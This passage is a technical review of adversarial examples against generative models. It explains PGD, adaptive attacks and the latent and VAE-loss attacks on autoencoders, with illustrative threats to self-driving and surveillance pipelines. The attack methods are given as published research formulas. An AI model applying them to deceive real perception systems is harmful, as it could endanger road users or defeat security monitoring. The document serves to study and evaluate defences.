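# Adversarial examples for generative models and the safety of perception systems that use them

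## Adversarial examples and the generative parts of a perception system

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model's output is wrong, while a person still sees the original content. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that AlexNet, an object-recognition neural network, had labelled correctly, and computed faint changes that made the network label them "ostrich". Over 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

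Most research since then has concerned classifiers like AlexNet. But a perception pipeline, the chain of components that turns sensor data into a description on which a system acts, can also include components that compress the image, remove noise from it, or measure how unusual the scene is. Generative models, which learn the distribution of their data well enough to produce new examples or score existing ones, can do all of these jobs. Small deliberate changes to their input can mislead them too, although "mislead" is harder to define when there is no correct label to compare the output with.

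### The attack as an optimisation problem

Take a classifier $f$ that assigns a label to an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces a label $l$ of the attacker's choice:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition ensures that the altered image is still a valid image. This is a targeted attack, because the attacker wants one particular wrong output. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do, so the first condition weakens to $f(x+r)\neq y$, where $y$ is the correct label. A model that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one, but one that withstands attacks aimed at one label may still fail against attacks aimed at another.

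Much later work fixes the size of the change in advance and asks how wrong the model can become. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta\in B} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. $B$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, usually every $\delta$ whose length is at most some limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget.

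A budget means little unless it states the distance used to measure the change. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value, so under an L-infinity budget of 8/255 the attacker can move every value by up to 8 brightness steps. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. Two changes with nearly the same L2 length can have very different L-infinity sizes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, and turning just three values from 0 to 1 gives 1.73. The first change looks like faint grain and the second like a few bright specks.

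The budget is also only a proxy for whether a person still sees the original content. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to such bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) includes a physical attack in which researchers defeated a sign classifier by sticking black and white stickers on road signs. The stickers exceed any small L-infinity budget, but a driver can still read the sign.

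*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation of why tiny changes suffice. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is now the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with $n$ even though the change per pixel stays the same. For an image with 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), weights of size 0.01 and a shift of 1/255, the sum moves by 5.9. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.015.

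For a linear model, this follows from arithmetic. The idea that deep networks fail for the same reason is a hypothesis, but they do tolerate random noise better than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. It got none right on adversarial versions with about one-sixteenth of that distortion.

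### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack the attacker has neither, and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

Black-box attacks work partly because adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. An attacker can build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and use the result on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations that fooled one small digit classifier on 100% of the altered digits. A second classifier of a different size misread 20.3% of the same digits, though it made no errors on digits altered with stronger random noise. Mądry and colleagues also found that transferred examples were less effective than direct attacks.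 They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to resist attack. It kept 46% accuracy against a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, and more than 64% against transferred examples. Black-box tests are therefore easier to pass than white-box tests.

An attacker may know about a system's defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. For a pipeline, this means optimising against the whole system, including any component meant to remove or detect perturbations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, including a classifier built from generative models. Almost all of the original evaluations had included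 attacks described as adaptive, but these often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that fitting attacks to defences cannot be automated.

Adversarial examples do not change the trained model. This makes them a separate problem from poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the model during training.

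### Projected gradient descent

The most common way of solving the maximisation problem above is projected gradient descent (PGD). With an L-infinity budget, each step is

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\left(x_i+\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y)\right)\right)$$

and the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point inside the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every pixel value this gives the direction, up or down, that increases the loss.
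3. Move every value by a small step $\gamma$ in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the budget. For L-infinity this means clipping each value that has strayed too far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps a thousand times, then start again from other random points and keep the best result.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and the budget is 8 brightness levels, so the attacker may use any value from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 103. If the gradient stays positive and $\gamma$ is 2, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection clips to 108. Every other pixel is updated in the same way at the same time. The method is called "descent" by convention, although the attacker is increasing the loss.

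PGD finds a bad input but does not guarantee that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist. So when a PGD attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may have been weak. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that tests of attack algorithms often have methodological flaws, and presents AttackBench, a common protocol and public leaderboard for finding which implementations come closest to a model's true worst case.

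Many generative components draw random numbers while they run, so the gradient an attacker needs differs from run to run. The attacker can average it over many runs, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Other components contain operations with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker can run the real component forwards but use a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Tramèr and colleagues note that for a denoising layer, the crudest approximation is often effective, which is to assume that the layer returns its input unchanged.

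### Discriminative and generative models

A discriminative model maps an input to a label or other decision without modelling how inputs arise. NIST writes that such models "learn only a decision boundary". Many estimate $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image. A generative model estimates something about $p(x)$, the distribution of images, so it can produce new images or assign a given image a likelihood (a probability or probability density).

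The earliest attacks of this kind targeted autoencoders, which consist of two networks. The encoder compresses an input $x$ into a much shorter code $z$, the latent representation, and the decoder turns $z$ into a reconstruction of the input, $\hat{x}=f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x))$. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and the model draws $z$ at random from the distribution they define. Training penalises poor reconstructions and codes whose distribution strays from a simple known one, usually a standard Gaussian. Similar codes should then decode to similar images. The decoder's output depends entirely on the few numbers in $z$, so an attacker who can change those numbers can change the whole image.

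Diffusion models make data by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, presents them as two coupled random processes, one that gradually destroys an image and one that learns to reverse the damage. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, fix in advance a small number $\beta_t$ for how much noise step $t$ adds. Writing $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$, one can jump straight from the clean image $x_0$ to its noisy version at any step:

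$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise. Their schedule has 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. At step 100 the image still has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32. By step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at the last step less than one per cent of the image's amplitude remains.

For the way back, a network $\eta_\theta$ learns to estimate the noise in a noisy image. Each reverse step subtracts a little of that estimate, rescales, and adds a small amount of fresh noise $\xi$ of size $\sigma_t$ (none at the final step):

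$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\eta_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t\xi$$

A thousand denoising steps turn pure noise into a new image. A shorter run can clean a real image after some noise is added to it. This cleaning is called purification when the aim is to remove an adversarial perturbation before another model receives the image. Because it starts from a real image, an attacker can manipulate that input.

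Attackers can also use generative models to create adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review, lists attacks on VAEs separately from AdvGAN, a method that uses a generative network to produce the perturbations. AdvGAN's target is a classifier, so its success is not evidence of whether a generative component inside a perception system is safe.

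NIST's index lists evasion, its term for attacks with adversarial examples, only under "predictive AI". Under "generative AI" it lists prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of private data, among others. An attack that feeds a perturbed camera frame to a compression network fits neither list well, although NIST acknowledges that generative models can perform predictive tasks.

### Success without a class boundary

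An attack on a classifier succeeds if it makes the label wrong, but a model that outputs an image has no such clear criterion. Any change to its input will change its output a little, so researchers have to decide how much change, and what kind, counts as a failure.

An attacker with a target image $x_t$ can look for a small $\delta$ that brings the reconstruction of $x+\delta$ close to $x_t$. An untargeted attacker can instead push that reconstruction as far as possible from the reconstruction of $x$. PGD needs only a new loss function for either attack. The weak point is the choice of distance. If the decoder erases a pedestrian who fills 20 by 50 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame, and each of those pixels is wrong by half the brightness range, the mean squared error over the frame is about 0.00012. An error of three brightness steps spread evenly over the whole frame gives roughly the same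 figure but would be harmless.

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) instead uses a judge, called an "oracle", which in practice is a person or another classifier. The paper defines the attack as the smallest change to $x$ that makes the oracle assign the model's output to the attacker's target class. This definition assumes that the model normally reconstructs unaltered inputs correctly. Without that assumption, errors that the model would have made anyway could count as successful attacks.

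Engineers usually set a threshold on a likelihood or other anomaly score, which creates a rough boundary between ordinary and strange inputs. An attacker then tries either to give a strange input an ordinary score or to push an ordinary input past the threshold and cause a false alarm. But nobody knows the true probability of a photograph, so there is no correct score to compare with. Ho and colleagues also found that most of the information their model needed to encode an image exactly described details too fine to see. Since the length of this code is another form of the likelihood, an invisible perturbation could change the score a lot.

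Attack success is hardest to judge when the output is text, because a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and generates text, can describe a junction correctly or wrongly in many different ways. If the attacker wants one exact sentence, a program can check for it. Otherwise a person or another model has to judge the meaning. Rando and colleagues, writing about language models in general, note that language models used as judges fall short of human judgement, may themselves be open to attack, and can give a nearly perfect score to a defence that resembles them and misses the same cases. They also point out that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved even for classifiers, where everyone agrees on what success means. Anyone reporting an attack success rate for a model that generates text therefore needs to say who or what judged the outputs.

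### An example pipeline

The following pipeline for a self-driving vehicle is an illustration and does not describe any particular product.

| Component | Job | Where a generative model can enter | What a successful attack could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Records frames | Nowhere | Nothing by itself; the attacker alters the scene or the recorded frame |
| Codec | Compresses frames and restores them | Encoder and decoder | A restored frame with an object missing or added |
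| Cleaning step | Removes noise and perturbations | Diffusion model or autoencoder | A "clean" frame with false content |
| Detector | Finds and labels objects | Usually nowhere; most detectors are discriminative | A missed pedestrian |
| Anomaly monitor | Raises an alarm at unusual frames | Model that assigns a likelihood | An ordinary score for a strange frame, or a false alarm |
| Planner | Chooses the next manoeuvre | VLM that describes the scene | A false description, then a wrong manoeuvre |
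| Simulator | Produces scenes for testing | World model, which generates how a scene will develop | Test video that makes the vehicle look safer than it is |

The codec comes before the detector, so if only the restored frame is passed on, the detector never receives the original. Even a perfectly accurate detector will then report a clear road if the decoder has produced an image of one. Kos and colleagues describe this danger in video surveillance, where a system that stores footage through a VAE may pass images chosen by an attacker to the programs that later analyse it. The anomaly monitor may not catch the attack, because a decoder tends to produce images that resemble its training data, and the monitor gives such images ordinary scores.

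The chain can also make an attack harder. A perturbation computed for the detector alone has to pass through compression and cleaning first, and either may remove it. An adaptive attacker would therefore run PGD through all of the components together, using the two techniques for randomness and missing gradients where necessary, to find one change to the scene or the frame that survives every stage. Engineers have to test whether this is feasible for a given pipeline as a whole, because results for the separate parts do not settle it.

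The simulator is different because it does not run in the vehicle. An attacker who alters the images or instructions it uses to generate video does not directly change how the vehicle drives, but can make the planner's test results unreliable. Engineers may then approve a planner based on scenes that could not have happened, or that left out the hazard they meant to test.

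## Autoencoders that reconstruct a different image

The first attacks on generative models targeted compression, the codec's job in the pipeline above. Kos and colleagues describe a sender and a receiver who exchange pictures over a network and share a trained VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes each picture and transmits only the latent representation, which the receiver decodes. The attacker cannot tamper with the bytes in transit but has a copy of the VAE. The attacker posts a slightly altered picture of a kitten on a web page, and the sender sends it to the receiver. The receiver's decoder then produces a different image, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

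Neither party can easily notice the difference, because the sender sees only a kitten and the receiver sees only a payment request. Encryption does not help, because the receiver gets exactly the code that the encoder produced.

An image can be compressed and reconstructed at different times as well as in different places. In the surveillance example from the previous section, one system is both sender and receiver. If it keeps only the compressed version, nobody can check the reconstruction against the original frames. This attack is harder, though, because the attacker must change what a camera records instead of supplying a finished file. Kos and colleagues altered image files directly, so their experiments are closer to the kitten scenario than to surveillance.

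### Two papers and a question of priority

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, also made autoencoders reconstruct an image chosen by the attacker. They released their paper in December 2016 and wrote that they knew of no earlier attempt to attack autoencoders. Kos and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no earlier attacks on generative models. They call the Tabacof paper concurrent and say in a footnote that it became public shortly after they published early drafts of their own.

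Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), however, credit the 2016 paper with introducing these attacks and say that Kos and colleagues "followed up" on it. Two of the three also wrote the 2016 paper, so they are crediting their own work. The formal publication date does not settle who was first either, since Kos and colleagues published their paper only in 2018, at an IEEE security workshop. Both groups name as their predecessor a 2015 work by Sara Sabour and colleagues, who altered one image so that a classifier's hidden layers responded as they would to another.

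### The VAE loss

One of the attacks reuses the function that trains the VAE. Kos and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}=-D_{\text{KL}}\left[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right]$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the distribution over codes that the encoder outputs for the image $x$, and $p(z)$ is usually a standard Gaussian. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term therefore penalises differences between $q(z\mid x)$ and $p(z)$. The second term is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image when $z$ is sampled from $q(z\mid x)$, so it is high when the reconstruction is good.

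Despite the name "loss", training maximises this expression, or equivalently minimises its negative. The reason for maximising it is the identity

$$\log p(x)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}+D_{\text{KL}}\left[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\right]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}$ is at most the log-likelihood of the image. It is usually called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Raising it raises the minimum possible value of the likelihood, which can't be computed directly for this kind of model.

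An attacker can compute gradients through a VAE even though $z$ is drawn at random. The VAE computes $z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where the encoder supplies the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\varepsilon$ is separate Gaussian noise, so gradients can pass through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as in any other network. In their main experiments, Kos and colleagues left out the noise and used $\mu$ as the code. When they restored the sampling, most reconstructions changed little and the attack generally still worked.

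They also attacked a VAE-GAN, which has the same encoder and decoder but adds a third network, the discriminator, during training. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the decoder learns from its output instead of a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The VAE-GAN's reconstructions were noticeably better, so most of the published results are for it.

### From an oracle to a loss function

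The previous section introduced the oracle, a judge who decides what the reconstruction shows. As a formula, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{x^*} L(x,x^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Oracle}\left(f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x^*))\right)=y_t$$

where $x^*$ is the altered image, $L$ is a distance such as L2, and $y_t$ is the class that the attacker wants the receiver to see. The classes do not have to be the obvious ones. With handwritten digits, a forger might want the same digit in someone else's handwriting. The attacker needs access to the model and some examples of the target class, but not the training data.

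A human oracle has no gradient, so nobody can run this optimisation as it stands. Kos and colleagues replace the condition with a loss:

$$\min_{x^*}\ \lambda L(x,x^*)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(x^*)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attack gives to staying close to the original image. Unlike in PGD, where the attacker fixes a perturbation budget first, the size of the change is a result of the attack, so readers have to consider it alongside the success rate.

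### Three ways to steer the decoder

The three attacks differ in what they use for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$.

In the classifier attack, the attacker freezes the generative model and trains a small classifier $f_{\text{class}}$ that predicts a label from the code $z$. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target label and the prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}=H\left(y_t,\ f_{\text{class}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x^*))\right)$$

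This reduces the problem to fooling a classifier, so every existing method for doing that applies. But the formula doesn't include the decoder, so the attacker relies on the decoder to turn each code into an image of the class the classifier assigns to it.

The VAE-loss attack does include the decoder. The attacker picks a target image $x_t$, computes its reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ once, and keeps the two terms of the VAE loss but compares the output with $\hat{x}_t$ instead of the input. With the signs arranged for minimising, this is

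$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[q(z\mid x^*)\,\|\,p(z)\right]+R\left(\hat{x}_t,\ \hat{x}^*\right)$$

where $\hat{x}^*$ is the reconstruction of the altered image and $R$ is the reconstruction error. Every step of the optimisation has to run the decoder as well as the encoder, which makes the attack slow.

The latent attack compares codes instead of images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}=\left\|f_{\text{enc}}(x_t)-f_{\text{enc}}(x^*)\right\|_2$$

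This attack also leaves out the decoder, but this time the omission does not matter, because two images with the same code have the same reconstruction. The target can also be the average code of many images. For example, an attacker who wants a zero with strokes of a certain thickness, but has no such image, can average the codes of zeros with thicker and thinner strokes.

Tabacof and colleagues also matched codes, but measured the mismatch with the KL divergence between the two distributions that the encoder outputs. For Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in one dimension of the code, that dimension contributes $(\mu_a-\mu_t)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the divergence, where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_t$ are the means for the altered image and the target. A gap of 0.5 between the means contributes 0.125 if $\sigma$ is 1, and 12.5 if $\sigma$ is 0.1. The KL version therefore penalizes a gap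 more in dimensions that the encoder specifies precisely, while the L2 version penalizes it equally in every dimension. They found that the KL version worked better on VAEs. For ordinary autoencoders, whose codes are single points, L2 was enough.

"Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders" (2016) also reports an attack that minimised the distance between the output and the target image, but this only made the reconstruction blurrier. Kos and colleagues say the attack sounds similar to their VAE-loss attack, which they found very successful, although the 2016 paper does not describe its exact setting. One likely reason for the blur is that a loss that compares pixels falls even when the output moves only partway towards the target. An equal mixture of the original and the target cuts the squared error to a quarter, yet shows neither image clearly.

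All of these attacks are targeted. Kos and colleagues also tried an untargeted latent attack, which pushes the code of the altered image as far as possible from the original code. It normally failed to produce anything reasonable, because the distance has no maximum and the optimiser keeps enlarging the perturbation to increase it. A fixed limit on the perturbation's size prevents this, and *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) describes later untargeted attacks that use one. In some settings a bad reconstruction is all an attacker needs. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, made imperceptible changes to AI-generated images that raised their reconstruction error, so that detectors relying on this error classified them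 as real photographs.

### The experiments

Kos and colleagues used three sets of images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, 32 by 32 pixels, often with parts of neighbouring digits in view. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which they scaled to 64 by 64 pixels. The codes had 50 numbers for MNIST, 1,024 for SVHN and 2,048 for CelebA.

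They ran 1,000 optimisation steps for each attack on MNIST. They also tried the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and got much worse results. With the VAE loss and no target, it changed the digit in none of 100 VAE reconstructions and two of 100 VAE-GAN reconstructions. The table gives the average perturbation size for the 1,000-step attacks. The root-mean-square change is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which makes it easier to compare across image sizes.

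| Images | Attack | Mean L2 distance | Root-mean-square change | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Classifier | 3.36 | 0.120 | 277 |
| MNIST | VAE loss | 3.68 | 0.131 | 734 |
| MNIST | Latent | 2.96 | 0.105 | 236 |
| SVHN | Classifier | 1.77 | 0.032 | 274 |
| SVHN | VAE loss | 2.36 | 0.043 | 895 |
| SVHN | Latent | 2.80 | 0.051 | 242 |
| CelebA | VAE loss | 8.98 | 0.081 | not reported |
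| CelebA | Latent | 9.78 | 0.088 | not reported |

The distances mean little unless we also know whether each attack worked. The classifier attack has the smallest distance on SVHN, 1.77, but Kos and colleagues could not find a value of $\lambda$ that made it succeed there.

On MNIST, the latent attack was clearly better than the classifier attack. With average codes as targets, it produced the intended digit 78% of the time, averaged over the 90 pairs of original and target digits. The classifier attack did so 22% of the time. These rates come from an automatic judge, described below.

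Kos and colleagues say that the VAE-loss attack did about as well as the latent attack on MNIST, but part of the evidence looks unreliable. One comparison lists identical success rates for the two attacks, to two decimal places, in all 90 pairs. The paper says this is expected because the target images are the same, but two different loss functions would be very unlikely to produce exactly the same counts in every pair. It seems more likely that a table was copied by mistake. Other tables give separate figures for the VAE-loss attack on MNIST, and these are also high.

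The difference on SVHN is much larger. With zero as the target, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 from the VAE-loss attack. The ranking is the same under the automatic judge over all pairs of digits, with averages of 51% for the latent attack and 3% for the VAE-loss attack.

On CelebA the order reversed. Kos and colleagues thought that most reconstructions from the latent attack reflected the target face very well, and that the VAE-loss attack did even better with slightly smaller perturbations. They gave no success rate, because faces have no natural classes. In their summary they nevertheless wrote that the latent attack consistently gave the best results, which is true only for the digits. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) also calls the latent attack the most effective one known, and *Certifiably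 Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) still ranks it first. But when Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues attacked two simple kinds of VAE, they saw a reversal like the one in Kos's results, with attacks on the latent code doing better on MNIST and attacks on the output doing better on CelebA.

A large enough perturbation might disturb a reconstruction whatever its pattern, so Kos and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits as a control. The reconstructions did not change significantly, so direction matters as well as size. The noise had the same magnitude as the perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, but the longer optimisation that produced the main results had no matching control.

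### Are autoencoders harder to fool than classifiers?

In the classifier attack, the classifier and the decoder take the same code as input, so the attack's effects on them can be compared directly. Before the attack, the classifier labeled 98.05% of the MNIST validation digits correctly. On the altered digits, its accuracy fell to 0% for nine of the ten target classes and to 2% for the other, and nearly all of its errors were the attacker's target label.

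The decoder often reconstructed the original digit anyway. Averaged over the 90 pairs, the automatic judge classified 48% of the reconstructions as the original digit, 22% as the target digit and 30% as a third digit. When the target was a four, it classified none of the reconstructions as fours, and most looked like fives.

Kos and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's errors. The classifier was trained only on codes of ordinary digits, and it sometimes gives a confident label to a code far from any of them. The attack finds such codes because they satisfy the loss with little change to the image. The decoder was not trained on them either, and may draw the old digit or something unrecognisable. In effect, the attack finds an adversarial example for the attached classifier, and as Wiyatno and colleagues also note in their review, fooling the classifier does not guarantee fooling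 the decoder.

Someone who tests a codec by attaching a classifier to its compressed codes may learn little about the pictures the decoder produces, even if the attack fools the classifier 100% of the time. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the decoder is safe because it resists this attack, since that resistance does not carry over to the latent attack, which targets the whole code.

Tabacof and colleagues compared autoencoders and classifiers more systematically. They trained autoencoders on MNIST, with every pixel reduced to black or white, and on SVHN, using much shorter codes of 20 and 100 numbers. For each of 25 random pairs of original and target image, they ran the latent attack with 100 different weights on the size of the perturbation, ranging from weights that allow almost no change to the input to weights that let the attacker change it freely. They then plotted each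 input's distance from the original against its reconstruction's distance from the target.

Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions essentially unchanged, and getting very close to the target took heavy distortion of the input. Between these extremes, the output moved closer to the target nearly in proportion to the change in the input. Tabacof and colleagues had hoped to find a point where a small extra change would suddenly replace the whole image, but found none. By adjusting the weight by hand, they did find some compromises in which the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target. MNIST was much more resistant than SVHN, and VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders.

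They then repeated the procedure on classifiers. The probability of the wrong class jumped suddenly as the perturbation grew. But the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts to probabilities, changed almost linearly, as the autoencoders' outputs had. The conversion creates the jump. With two classes, a logit difference that rises steadily from −4 to 4 raises the probability of the wrong class from 2% to 98%. Almost half of that rise happens between −1 and 1, a quarter of the distance.

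Tabacof and colleagues conclude that this conversion helps the attacker of a classifier. The conversion explains the shape of the probability curve, but probably not all of the difference in difficulty. A classifier outputs the label with the largest logit, so the attacker only has to push the wrong logit slightly above the right one. An attacker who wants an autoencoder to produce a particular image has to bring hundreds or thousands of pixel values close to their targets, and moving them only halfway produces a bad picture.

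Kos and colleagues sound more optimistic about the attacks than Tabacof and colleagues, partly because they define success more loosely. They count a reconstruction as a success if it shows a zero of any shape, whereas Tabacof and colleagues measure the distance to one particular image. The experiments also differ in the models and the lengths of the codes, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the definition of success. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used the stricter approach on faces as well and developed a measure that needs no threshold for success. They found no attack that reproduced the target convincingly while keeping the input change imperceptible.

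Even the successful attacks by Kos and colleagues used large perturbations. The latent attack's root-mean-square change on MNIST was 0.105, or about 27 of 255 brightness steps. That is 16 times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed to turn AlexNet's labels into "ostrich". The comparison is loose, because AlexNet takes much larger images, which let an attacker spread the change over many more pixels. But a change of this size is often visible on a small image. Kos and colleagues examined 12 SVHN examples with zero as the target. Eleven reconstructions showed a zero, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros, and two more looked like either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether one focused on the light or dark areas. The sender might have noticed something odd in those four cases.

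### The reconstruction feedback loop

An attacker who wants thousands of examples cannot check each one by eye. Kos and colleagues therefore built their automatic judge from the attached classifier. Asking it to label the altered image directly would be useless, because the classifier attack is designed to fool it. They pass the image through the VAE once and classify the result:

$$\hat{x}^*=f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x^*)),\qquad \hat{y}=f_{\text{class}}(f_{\text{enc}}(\hat{x}^*))$$

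Suppose the classifier labels the code of an altered seven as zero, but the decoder still draws a seven. This reconstruction lacks the attacker's perturbation, so the encoder gives it a code typical of sevens, the classifier labels that code as seven, and the judge correctly records a failed attack. If the decoder had drawn a zero, the second pass would have produced "zero" and the judge would have recorded a success. Kos and colleagues report how often $\hat{y}$ differs from the original class and how often it equals the target class. They exclude images that already belonged to the target class.

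They write that the loop improved the classifier's accuracy against their attacks by 60% on average, but do not give a starting value. They probably mean percentage points, since a 60% relative increase in an accuracy near zero would be tiny. The results also varied widely between attacks. After the loop, the classifier recovered the original digit in 48% of the examples from the classifier attack, but in only 15% of those from the latent attack with average codes. This difference is expected, because reconstruction can undo a change that only confused the classifier, but if the decoder has already drawn the wrong digit, a second pass has only that digit to work from.

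The 60% gain shows that the loop classifies more accurately than the bare classifier, but it does not measure how secure the loop would be as a defence, which would be a form of purification. The attacks in this experiment were not adaptive, because none of the three losses included the second pass. Every network in the loop has gradients, so an attacker could add the loop to the loss and optimise through all of it. Wiyatno and colleagues similarly warn, based on these attacks, against naively favouring generative models as a defence, since they can be attacked as well.

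### Limits of the evidence

The largest images in either paper were 64 by 64 pixels. Kos and colleagues left more varied photograph datasets, such as ImageNet, to future work. Larger images give the attacker more values to change, which could make the attack easier, but the encoder also has more content to preserve. Neither paper's results show which effect is stronger.

The models were also not practical codecs. An SVHN image is 3,072 bytes, but its code of 1,024 numbers would be 4,096 bytes at the usual four bytes per number, so sending the code would take more bandwidth than sending the image. Modern learned codecs round their codes and pack them efficiently, and the rounding might remove some perturbations. Kos and colleagues mention neural compression schemes that existed at the time but did not attack them.

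Both groups gave the attacker full access to the model. That assumption is reasonable for a codec, because every user needs a copy and an attacker can pose as a user. It is less clearly reasonable for a surveillance system whose maker keeps the model private. Neither group tested whether its adversarial examples transfer to an autoencoder the attacker has never seen.

The success rates also depend on how the reconstructions are judged. The automatic method uses the attacker's own classifier, which takes its input from the same encoder that the attacker manipulates. Kos and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy for MNIST but not for SVHN. For the SVHN latent attack with zero as the target, an average of 61% of the reconstructions passed the classifier, whereas a count by eye gave about 85 out of 100. The two figures cover different samples, so part of the gap may be chance, but the classifier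 may also mislabel zeros that a person would recognise. Kos and colleagues did not report a test in which independent viewers said what they saw in the reconstructions and whether the altered inputs still looked like the originals.

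## Measuring the robustness of autoencoders

Kos et al. and Tabacof et al. disagreed about how easily an attacker can fool an autoencoder, partly because they had no common way to measure it. The obvious method is to attack the model with increasingly large perturbations and measure how much the reconstruction degrades. A model scores well if its reconstructions degrade little, but that can also happen because the attack was weak. Several autoencoders that scored well lost much of their apparent resistance when researchers tried a different attack.

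### The distortion–distortion curve

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues turned the graphs of Tabacof and colleagues into a single score. These graphs, which they named distortion–distortion plots, show the input's distance from the original on the horizontal axis and the reconstruction's distance from the target on the vertical axis. For each pair of images, they ran the attack with 51 weights on the size of the perturbation, and each run gave one point on the plot.

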